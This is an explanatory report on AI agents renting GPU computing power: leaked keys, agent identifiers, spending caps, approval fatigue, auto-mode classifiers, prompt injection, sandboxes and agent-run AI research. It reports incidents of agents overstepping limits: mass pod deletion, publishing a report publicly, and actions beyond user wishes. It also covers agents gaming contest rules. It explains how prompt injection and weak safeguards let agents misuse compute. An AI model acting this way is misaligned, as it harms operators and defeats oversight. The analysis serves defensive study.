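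An agent that uses its operator's account doesn't have to pass any of these checks itself. The provider checks the customer when the account opens. After that, it checks only that each order carries a valid key and that the account has enough credit. Unless the software adds a tag identifying the source, an order looks much the same whether it came from the operator, a script, an agent or a thief who copied the key. If the operator runs ten agents with one key, the provider can't tell which of them rented the machine.

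A strict identity check, such as verifying a passport, establishes who is responsible for the bill, but not whether that person knew about the order.

### How leaked keys turn into stolen computing power

A thief can often get a key without breaking into anything, because developers publish files that contain keys by mistake. Some of these files end up on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other people run programs that search for keys. The thief uses the key to order machines, and the provider starts them because the key is valid. The thief can then use the machines or sell access to them, and the account holder gets the bill.

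Connecting agents to providers creates more files that contain keys. The security company GitGuardian reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that it found 24,008 different secrets in publicly visible settings files for MCP servers, of which 2,117 still worked. It partly blames set-up guides that tell users to paste keys directly into these files. Hyperbolic's and io.net's guides both do this. io.net's example for Claude Code saves the key in the project's folder, in a settings file that teams normally share along with their code.

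GitGuardian sells protection against leaks, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* warns that counts like these depend on what the company treats as a secret. Even a working key may never have been stolen. But academic research also points to a real problem. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 valid keys exposed on the web for 14 popular services, including cloud platforms.

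Thieves can find and use leaked cloud keys very quickly. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test in which researchers deliberately leaked keys for Amazon's cloud. People used the keys leaked on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and those leaked on several other sites within hours or days. In an older test, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, a leaked key drew more than 1,000 requests in the first minute to start machines of the largest size available.

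Some people who try leaked keys are not thieves. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted test keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. A security firm might try a key to see whether it works, but would have no obvious reason to use it to order a thousand large machines.

Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen Amazon credentials to start a GPU machine. The machine would have cost the victim $23,600 a month, or about $32 an hour, if nobody had noticed. The attackers had first tried to start a larger one, and they also ran several companies' AI models at the victim's expense.

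Large cloud companies provide some automatic protection. Amazon suspended the account in Comparitech's test without waiting for the owner, and *Keys on Doormats* notes that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys, notify the owner or both. Owners are often slow to act. GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. An operator who expects an agent to rent machines at night may be even slower to notice a theft, since an unfamiliar machine on the account could be the agent's.

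### Identifiers for agents

If someone complains about a rented machine, the provider can look up the account holder but may not know which agent gave the order or which company runs the agent's model. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to an agent's requests so that others can trace an action to the agent, its user, the model's developer and the deployer, which runs the model for users.

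*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed design, in which each session of an AI system, roughly one conversation with a user, gets its own identifier. The identifier comes with other information, such as documentation of the system, records of past incidents and links to any agents that the session started. In one of the paper's examples, an agent malfunctions and disrupts online services. A service can cancel the agent's API token, but the agent can move to another service. With an identifier, the first service could alert the deployer, who could shut the agent down everywhere. A GPU provider could also alert the deployer if an agent kept misusing rented machines.

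The name an agent gives isn't enough to establish who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, describes a hypothetical case in which investigators find an agent in a network's logs under the name of a Claude model. They can't tell from the name whether Anthropic, a customer or somebody else sent the agent. The paper argues for "thin identity", a reliable link from an AI's actions to a human or organisation that can answer for them.

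Identifying the model doesn't show who is behind an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents running the same release have the same hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. It argues for identifiers that cryptographic software generates without a central authority. These can be unique, but anyone can generate as many as they like, so somebody still has to check who is behind each one.

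One objection to agent identifiers is privacy. Even if an identifier does not contain the user's name, Chan and colleagues warn that activity records could reveal who the user is, and that companies could track an agent across services much as they use cookies to track people across websites. A government could also force the deployer to hand over users' names. Showing a user's identity only to certain authorities would partly address these concerns, but those authorities could still pass it on.

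Identifiers can also be false. An attacker's agent could present an innocent user's identifier, and that user might then have to prove that the system was wrong. A digital signature can show who issued an identifier, but it can't stop the rightful holder from lending it to someone else. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on identifiers alone.

For GPU rental, the hardest problem is agents that don't present an identifier. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no deployer to issue one. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue identifiers to such users, and say that other services could limit requests without one. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a business can't easily demand identifiers if it also serves ordinary software, which doesn't have them. GPU providers are in this position because customers'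 scripts use the same functions as agents do, so an agent could leave out its identifier and pass for a script.

A provider could avoid this problem by checking every account holder, whatever software they use. Those checks would supply most of the "thin identity" the legal paper proposes. An agent identifier would still help identify which of the customer's agents placed an order and who could shut that agent down, but only if the agent presented one.

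There is little evidence so far on whether identifiers work in practice. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, said it was too early to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale. People can already register an agent's wallet in public blockchain registries, but registration is voluntary and nobody verifies ownership claims. Hodge found that most participants hadn't registered.

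## Spending limits, approvals and isolation

GPU providers check little more than the key and the credit when an order arrives, so limiting what an agent can order is mostly up to the operator. The operator can issue a more restricted key, use a connector that checks each rental, have someone approve the agent's actions, or keep the agent on an isolated machine.

### Read-only keys and warning labels

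One way to limit an agent's spending is to give it a read-only key, such as the one Massed Compute offers for its MCP server. An agent with this key can look up prices, running machines and billing settings, but the server hides the tools that launch, restart or terminate machines and those that change SSH keys. The agent can't run up a bill by launching machines, but if it notices an idle one, it can only report it, not shut it down to stop the charges.

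Labels that mark tools as read-only or destructive offer less protection because they work only if the harness acts on them. A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) calls every such label a hint. A server could falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so a harness shouldn't rely on labels from an unknown server.

The labels also fit rentals badly. The format treats "destructive" as the opposite of "additive", and renting a machine adds something, so a developer who follows the post's advice could label a rental tool as non-destructive. A harness that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then rent an H200 without asking anyone. Massed Compute avoids this by counting launches as destructive. Runpod presumably counts renting as destructive too, but the only example it gives is a deletion. The July specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) advises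 that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require harnesses to ask in any particular way.

### A worked example: three rentals under a $50 cap

The open-source connector prime-intellect-mcp lets Claude Code and other agents rent machines from the GPU provider Prime Intellect. It combines several safeguards, and its code is short enough to check. PyPI's *recent updates for prime-intellect-mcp* (2026) dates its first version to May 5, 2026. It is a small independent project, so its flaws are weak evidence of how large providers build their own tools. The developer's description, PyPI's *prime-intellect-mcp*, promises "hard spend caps" and gives the aim as "not waking up to a $400 bill".

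The agent first asks for a quote, which comes with a token that expires after 60 seconds. This prevents the agent from renting based on a price it read an hour ago, but it can still accept a bad price before the token expires.

To rent the machine, the agent sends the token, the number of hours it plans to keep the machine, and a field called "confirm". The connector rents the machine if the field is true and only returns a preview if it's false. The developer writes that the connector rents a machine "only after you say confirm=True", but in the code for Glama's *pod_create*, the agent supplies the value. It can set the field to true on its first call, without anyone seeing the preview. A person approves the rental only if the harness pauses before the call to ask. The field does prevent an accidental rental when the agent forgets to fill it in.

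The connector then checks the hourly price against an hourly limit, and the planned cost (the hourly price times the planned hours) against both a total limit and the wallet balance. Suppose the operator keeps the default hourly limit of $5, raises the total limit from the default $40 to $50, and has $150 in the wallet. The agent rents three machines at once, each at $2 an hour for 24 hours.

| Check | Limit | Each machine | All three machines |
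|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly price | $5 | $2, passes | $6 |
| Price times planned hours | $50 | $48, passes | $144 |
| Price times planned hours, against the wallet | $150 | $48, passes | $144 |

All three rentals pass, so the agent can commit $144 under a $50 cap. The comparison function, shown in Glama's *get_wallet_balance*, receives the price and hours of one machine and doesn't count the others. The documentation in Glama's *prime-intellect-mcp* likewise describes the total limit as applying to "a single pod". But the setting is named PRIME_MAX_TOTAL_USD, so an operator could easily mistake it for a limit on everything the agent spends.

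The wallet check might not help. If Prime Intellect charges as time passes, three rentals within a few minutes could all pass the check with only $60 in the wallet, and the money would run out after 10 hours. If the connector can't read the balance, it skips the check, though Prime Intellect may still refuse an account with no money.

This looks easy to fix, because the connector already saves each machine's price and planned hours in a file. If it added up the planned costs, it would refuse the second machine, which would bring the total to $96. Burnix, a small tool on GitHub that caps spending on AI models, similarly counts money reserved for requests that are still running.

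Another small connector, GitHub's *bitlaunch-mcp*, by default allows at most two machines to run at once, at no more than $1 an hour each. It also refuses to rent a new machine if the balance wouldn't cover 24 hours of use. An operator who raised the hourly limit to $2 could get two of the three machines in the example, for a total of $96 a day. These limits don't end a rental, so the spending could continue until the prepaid balance ran out.

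The same ambiguity affects limits on other kinds of spending. An example in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* sets a cap of $100 a day for a group of contractors. The cap applies to each contractor separately, so ten of them could spend $1,000 a day.

Operators can also end up with a limit they didn't intend. If someone enters the total limit as "20 USD" instead of "20", prime-intellect-mcp can't parse it and uses the default of $40 without a warning. When the connector refuses a rental, it returns an error message with instructions to choose a cheaper GPU or raise the cap. The developer of bitlaunch-mcp, which sends similar messages, argues that they keep a person involved in changing the limits. They do so only if the agent can't change the settings itself, so the operator should keep the settings and the key where the agent's shell can't reach them.

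### Warning about a machine or shutting it down

The total spending limit in prime-intellect-mcp depends on how long the agent plans to keep a machine, but the connector doesn't end the rental when that time is up. A $2-an-hour machine planned for 24 hours costs $144 if it runs for three days.

The connector does have a tool for finding forgotten machines. According to the code in Glama's *pod_check_runaway*, it lists machines that have run longer than planned or cost more than 80% of the total limit, and suggests terminating them. It runs only when the agent calls it and doesn't shut anything down. In the example, it would first list the three machines after 20 hours, when each had cost $40, for a total of $120. The developer plans to add optional automatic termination in a later version.

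The provider could enforce a time limit instead, which would work even if the operator's computer was off. But the sample request in Prime Intellect's *Create Pod* has a field for maximum price and none for maximum running time.

An independent connector for Runpod, written for a research project on underwater robots, does more to stop machines. It allows one machine per robot and ends any job that exceeds its time limit. Ending a job doesn't stop the charges, so the connector can also stop the machine afterwards. It includes a separate monitoring program that only sends alerts.

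The same connector has an idle watchdog, which is meant to check the machine every five minutes and stop it after an hour without activity. As of August 9, 2026, the watchdog had never worked, because its installation check had failed every time. Even a successful check would have shown only that the watchdog could read the machine's status, not that it could stop the machine. The developer documents this and recommends a backup timer on the user's Mac, but closing the laptop could interrupt the timer. An operator who relies on automatic shutdown should test it on a cheap machine first.

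Automatic shutdown can also do harm. A timer might end a good training run an hour before it finishes, so the job needs to save its progress somewhere else as it runs.

### Do people read what they approve?

A person could catch mistakes that a badly designed cap misses, but only if they read the approval requests. For example, someone who has just approved two $48 machines might ask why the agent wants a third.

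According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates prove little on their own, because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During a coding session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people get tired of reading them.

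Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with automated review, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator spending their own money. They might have been more careful with their own files, though this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports better results with people. The study's 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading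 private data.

The rules worked worst, blocking about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than approval of each action. The 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes. They faced 245 excessive actions in total, and 148 went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The rules therefore blocked about 40%, which implies that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60%, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

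The two studies used different people and tasks, but the number of requests may explain part of the gap. Yan's participants had only 18 actions to supervise and no other work, while Anthropic's testers were busy coding and some had already answered more than 50 requests. Rental requests may also be few, since an agent may rent only one or two machines a day. A person might therefore read them properly even after clicking through dozens of shell commands. Neither study tested GPU rentals, so this is a guess.

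An approval request also has to give the person enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. To judge a rental request, the person needs to see the price of the machine, the planned hours, the machines already running and the total cost.

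Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since users may just want a different approach. But a user who sees "three machines for 24 hours, $144" in a plan can object before the agent spends anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards.

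In 12 interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people could describe occasions when they had supervised an AI less closely, but they had not necessarily noticed at the time. An operator who sincerely claims to check every rental may therefore be mistaken.

### How often agents run without asking

Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These figures cover all kinds of coding work, so they don't show how many agents can rent GPUs without asking.

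*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, found a similar pattern. Of the 16 users of AI agents it surveyed, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to get rid of a request, and only three said they read requests carefully. It also tests a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a specific set of similar actions instead of everything a tool can do. For GPU rental, that could mean always allowing one small card at under $1 an hour and asking the user about anything larger.

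### Letting a model approve actions

A harness can also have another AI model approve actions. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A downloaded project's settings file can't switch the user into auto mode, which matters because a stranger may have written it.

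Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which let through actions such as reading a file. A model called a classifier then sorts the riskier actions into safe and unsafe. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness passes the decision to a person, or ends the program if it is running unattended.

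The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The overlap between its results and the testers' implies that 110 commands, about 10%, got past both the classifier and the person. Anthropic also tested an earlier version on real behaviour. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The sample of 52 is small, but it comes from real sessions, so the 17% miss rate may be a better guide than the 89%.

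In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods and delete other pods, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A spending cap would not have stopped them, because deleting machines lowers the bill.

Auto mode's classifier, in turn, may miss wasteful spending. Anthropic describes its default rules as covering the destruction or leaking of data, weaker security, untrusted code and services, and actions that bypass review or affect other people. Wasted money isn't on that list. If a user asks for a training run and the agent rents a second machine it doesn't need, the classifier might allow it. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* describes a similar problem in which agents did more than users had asked while staying within their permissions. Auto mode therefore doesn't replace a spending cap,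 and Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Hostile text that an agent obeys

Attackers can also get an agent to misuse computing power through prompt injection. They put instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. For example, an agent that downloads a project to train a model might find an instruction in the project's documentation to rent eight GPUs and run the attacker's program on them.

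The software developer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" that makes data theft possible: an agent can read private data, reads untrusted text, and can send information out. Model Context Protocol uses this idea to argue that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. An attacker can steal computing power without access to private data if the agent reads untrusted text and can rent machines and run programs on them.

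Some safeguards hold up better than others against a hijacked agent. A read-only key still prevents rentals, and a cap on total spending still limits the loss. A confirmation field doesn't help, because the hijacked agent fills it in. A person would probably refuse an unexpected request for eight GPUs, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't refuse dangerous commands, even though they had seemed likely to.

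Auto mode adds two defences. A program scans the text that tools return and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack. Auto mode also keeps this text from the classifier, so the text can't directly influence the classifier's decision. But this leaves the classifier with less information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job with a particular number, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

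Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test AI agents against prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run 10 times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automated review turned on and 19.03% with full access and no review. The attackers' goals included data theft and financial fraud, but not GPU rentals.

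These results don't show that the problem is solved. Zero successes in 72 different scenarios would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. The attackers also hadn't adapted their text to the models in the test, as a determined attacker would. And the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without it.

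In a separate, harder test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately difficult.

### Isolated machines and network restrictions

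An agent on an isolated machine, or sandbox, can reach only the files and network addresses that the operator allows. If an agent in a sandbox deletes everything it can find, the operator's other files survive. A sandbox can also keep keys out of the agent's reach. Sandboxes are especially useful for agents that never ask for permission. Prime Intellect's agent, for example, never asks for approval and runs with all the permissions of the user who starts it. Prime Intellect therefore recommends running it in a sandbox, according to E2B, a company that provides sandboxes.

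Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval requests people have to read, because the harness can let harmless commands run without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code, and adds that running commands without asking is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

A sandbox doesn't limit spending, however. An agent needs a network connection to the provider to rent a GPU, and if the operator allows that connection, the agent can order as many machines from inside the sandbox as from outside. The rented machine is also outside the sandbox. It has its own internet connection, and the restrictions on the operator's computer don't apply to it, so an operator who gives an isolated agent a rental tool and a shell also gives it a second computer with few restrictions.

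The operator can also restrict what the rented machine connects to. A training job might need to reach only the site that hosts the model, the sites that supply its software and the place where it saves the results. Blocking everything else would make it harder for a hijacked agent to send the operator's documents to a stranger or join an attack on another company. It wouldn't stop the agent from using the GPU for the wrong job, such as training a different model on files it already has.

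Network rules also can't screen what the agent sends to an approved site. In another incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked it. A network rule that allowed code downloads from that site could easily have let the report through.

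## Agents that run AI experiments, and the self-improvement loop

An agent that can rent GPUs and run commands on them can also train AI models. Hyperbolic went further in its launch post, claiming that "AI agents can now train and fine-tune themselves". It described an agent that notices a gap in its own abilities, rents the hardware it needs and undergoes more training, in "a feedback loop of continuous improvement".

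Even an agent that has its own model's weights would need a lot of hardware to fine-tune them. The version of Llama 3.1 in the post has 405 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes each, full fine-tuning would need about 6,500 GB of memory, or at least 81 H100s. If H100s are rented in machines of eight, the agent would need 11 machines, which would cost $220 an hour at $2.50 per GPU. Training an adapter would be much cheaper, since the fixed parameters fit on 11 GPUs. Hyperbolic doesn't name an agent that has done either kind of training, or explain how an agent would find out whether the training had made it better.

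*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design increasingly capable successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later used the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that make a system better at improving itself, rather than at some other task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so today's systems make a change and measure the result.

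People now use Yudkowsky's term for so many things that two researchers at METR (2026) and their co-authors stopped using it in a technical sense. Some apply it whenever AI helps improve AI, and others only when the process runs without people or keeps getting faster. A useful test, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. An agent that makes a much weaker model better at school mathematics doesn't pass this test.

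### Which steps agents already carry out

A full loop has six steps, and agents can do at least part of each.

| Step | What agents do today | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Read earlier results and suggest the next experiment | Choose the goal |
| Get computing power | Rent a machine or submit a job | Supply the account, the money and often the GPUs |
| Train | Write the code, start the run and repair it after a crash | Set the time limit |
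| Measure | Run a test and read the score | Write the test and keep the agent from changing it |
| Keep or discard | Compare the score with the best so far | Check whether the gain is real |
| Use the improved system in the next round | Continue with a better harness | Decide when a newly trained model replaces the old one |

A single turn from *Athanor* covers several of these steps. Twelve hours into a campaign, a program monitoring the log of a training run restarted the agent. The agent compared the model's answers before training with those after 25 training steps, and wrote a short program to find answers that kept repeating the same text. It then read the training software's code and wrote a routine that makes the model produce a quarter of its practice answers by always choosing the most likely next word. It also removed the larger logic puzzles from the training data, leaving 6,398.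 It started a job to prepare the new data and stopped the old run.

The last step in the table is the hardest for agents because they usually improve something other than themselves. It matters a lot whether an agent is working on its own harness, a small model's training script, the further training of an existing model, or a laboratory's next frontier model.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

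A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own harness and then run in the edited version. The agent doesn't need a GPU for this if it reaches its model over the internet.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, keeps an archive of versions of one coding agent. It picks a version, has that version change its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. It adds a working new version to the archive even if it isn't the best so far, because a later change might build on it. The agent's score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. SICA, another system from the same year, always uses the best version so far to make the next change, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of similar problems.

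This comes closer to Hyperbolic's claim than anything else here, because the improved agent does the next round of work. But the model's weights stay the same, and the gains come from changes like better file-editing tools. Both systems also started from very simple harnesses, so an agent that starts from a polished commercial one probably has less to gain.

A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly tried an informal version of this loop. He had written 15 skills for Claude Code, most of which failed when agents used them in the background, so he assigned one agent to rewrite each skill. In under an hour, 13 came back with clearer descriptions and the missing permissions added, but three of those had also got worse in other ways. One agent had deleted a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had written down its purpose. Another had made a description so precise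 that the skill no longer responded to misspelled requests. He found these faults only by reading the results himself. An agent that edits its own harness can similarly remove a safeguard without intending to escape control.

### Autoresearch

Most of the published experiments involve training small models. In March 2026, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gave a coding agent one GPU and the code for training a small language model. The project has three important files. One prepares the data and contains the test, and the agent isn't supposed to change it. The second is the training script, where the agent can change anything, including the model's design. The third contains instructions written by a person.

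Each training run lasts five minutes. The script then measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits, so a lower number is better. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. He tells users to disable all the coding agent's permission requests, since nobody will be awake to answer them.

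Garry's List describes a published chart of one of his runs, in which the agent tried 83 experiments and kept the changes from 15. These included halving the amount of text per training step, which allows more steps in five minutes, and adding a short warm-up at the start. O'Reilly reports a longer run by Karpathy, with 700 experiments in 48 hours. One GPU couldn't fit that many at five minutes each, so Karpathy presumably used several or made the runs shorter.

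Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study at Carnegie Mellon University, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. The three tasks were to train a language model that fits into 16 MB (Parameter Golf), a somewhat more conventional small language model (NanoChat-D12), and an image classifier that reaches 96% accuracy in as little training time as possible (CIFAR-10 Airbench96). Each agent had a speciality, such as data or the model's design, and all could read a shared record of earlier trials. Once the study began, no person chose an experiment or repaired a failed one.

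| Run | Experiments | Kept | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, published chart | 83 | 15 | 18% | Lower prediction error |
| Autoresearch, 48-hour run | 700 | 20 | 3% | 11% faster training |
| Autoresearch, O'Reilly author's overnight run | 40 | 9 | 23% | 5.9% lower prediction error |
| Parameter Golf | 900 | 36 | 4% | 0.81% lower prediction error |
| NanoChat-D12 | 200 | 5 | 3% | 38.7% higher test score |
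| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 97 | 4 | 4% | 4.6% less training time |

The share of kept changes depends a lot on the starting point. Parameter Golf began from the best public entry, where most of the easy gains were gone. Each trial could use eight H100s for ten minutes, so 900 trials could take up to 1,200 GPU-hours and cost about $3,000 at $2.50 an hour, for an improvement of less than 1%. The 38.7% improvement on NanoChat was much larger, but an agent had found that part of the code was running slowly, and fixing it let the model train on more text in the same time. That is useful engineering, but it shows little progress in understanding how to train models.

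Across Ning and colleagues' three tasks, 592 experiments ran properly but improved nothing. About 560 more crashed, ran out of time or broke one of the task's limits. These failures were useful to later agents. In a separate comparison on Parameter Golf, agents with access to the shared record found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents without it found three in the same number of trials.

Ning and colleagues write that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One reason may be the rule for deciding which changes to keep. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps only immediate gains is doing a local search. If an idea makes the model worse at first and improves it only after two more changes, the agent discards it after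 the first experiment.

The pattern also works outside AI, on any problem where results can be measured quickly and reliably. O'Reilly reports that Tobi Lütke of the software company Shopify applied it to a program for building web pages and made the program 53% faster with 93 automated changes.

But the measurement can fail without anyone noticing. In the O'Reilly author's run, a program that tidies code changed one training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The agent checked its own record of changes instead of the file that ran, so it kept proposing experiments and recording plausible numbers. The author lost about four hours of computing time and discovered the fault only when he wondered why the results had stopped improving.

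More importantly for Hyperbolic's claim, autoresearch improves a small language model, not the agent (Claude or Codex) that proposes the changes. After 700 experiments, the agent has a longer record to read, but its weights haven't changed, and the small model is far too weak to take over the research. This would become a self-improvement loop only if the company behind the agent used the discoveries to train its next model.

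Small training experiments can produce methods that are useful elsewhere. According to METR (2026), people working on a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun invented a training method called Muon, which other developers widely adopted. But a change that suits a five-minute run on one GPU may not help a model that takes months to train on tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Agents compared with experts on a budget

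METR used the same contest to compare agents with people. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. By April, the organisers had credited four recent records to AI agents, according to an earlier note from METR (2026).

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of GPUs and of running the model, and started them from the March 2026 record. Each could use 32 H100s for up to five days. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation when METR repeated the measurements.

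To estimate what people would cost for the same work, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had a model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, people would have gained about 4% with the full $10,000. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same result the "expenditure horizon". For Opus 4.8, this was $3,300, and the agent was the better buy only below that amount.

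The exact horizon is very uncertain. If a 1% speed-up costs $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's set-up was also wasteful, since the agents always had 32 GPUs available and spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have changed the greatest speed-up the agents reached.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. Some changes exploited the contest's rules, for example by freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

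*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why agents start well and then stall. It compares an agent to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. Running the robot again doesn't double the harvest, because the low branches are already bare. A better robot would reach higher, so METR's result may not hold for models better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest it tested. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

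### Post-training another model

A base model, which has been trained on a huge amount of text, can continue a passage but isn't much good at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work. An agent gets a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, for 28 combinations.

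In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model called Gemma to write short programs. It found a dataset, removed examples that resembled the test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. The command timed out nearly six hours later, with training only 38% complete. The agent tried again with 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and began a final round of training with 48 minutes left. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62, and the GPU time would have cost about $23.

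The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2%, averaged over all the combinations with more weight on the harder tests. The base models scored 7.5% without post-training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models how to format an answer. Base models reached 18.1% without post-training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt.

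*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports much higher scores of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and 39.0% for a new harness running GLM-5.2. Agents have therefore gone from closing 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions to closing 72% in about eight months.

GLM-5.2 scored only 31.7% in Claude Code, so the new harness makes a large difference. TrainExplorer first has an agent choose possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then change one part of the training at a time to see which change helped. Without this guidance, agents tend to stay with the first method they think of. TrainExplorer switched methods in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. People designed this harness, but an agent that can rewrite harnesses might find similar improvements.

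The comparison with official models favors the agents in one way, because the agents produce a separate model for each test, while the developers had to make one model for all tasks. Agents do best where a narrow skill is enough. On a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 94%, compared with 85% for the official models. On competition mathematics, they scored 7.5%, compared with 29% for the official models.

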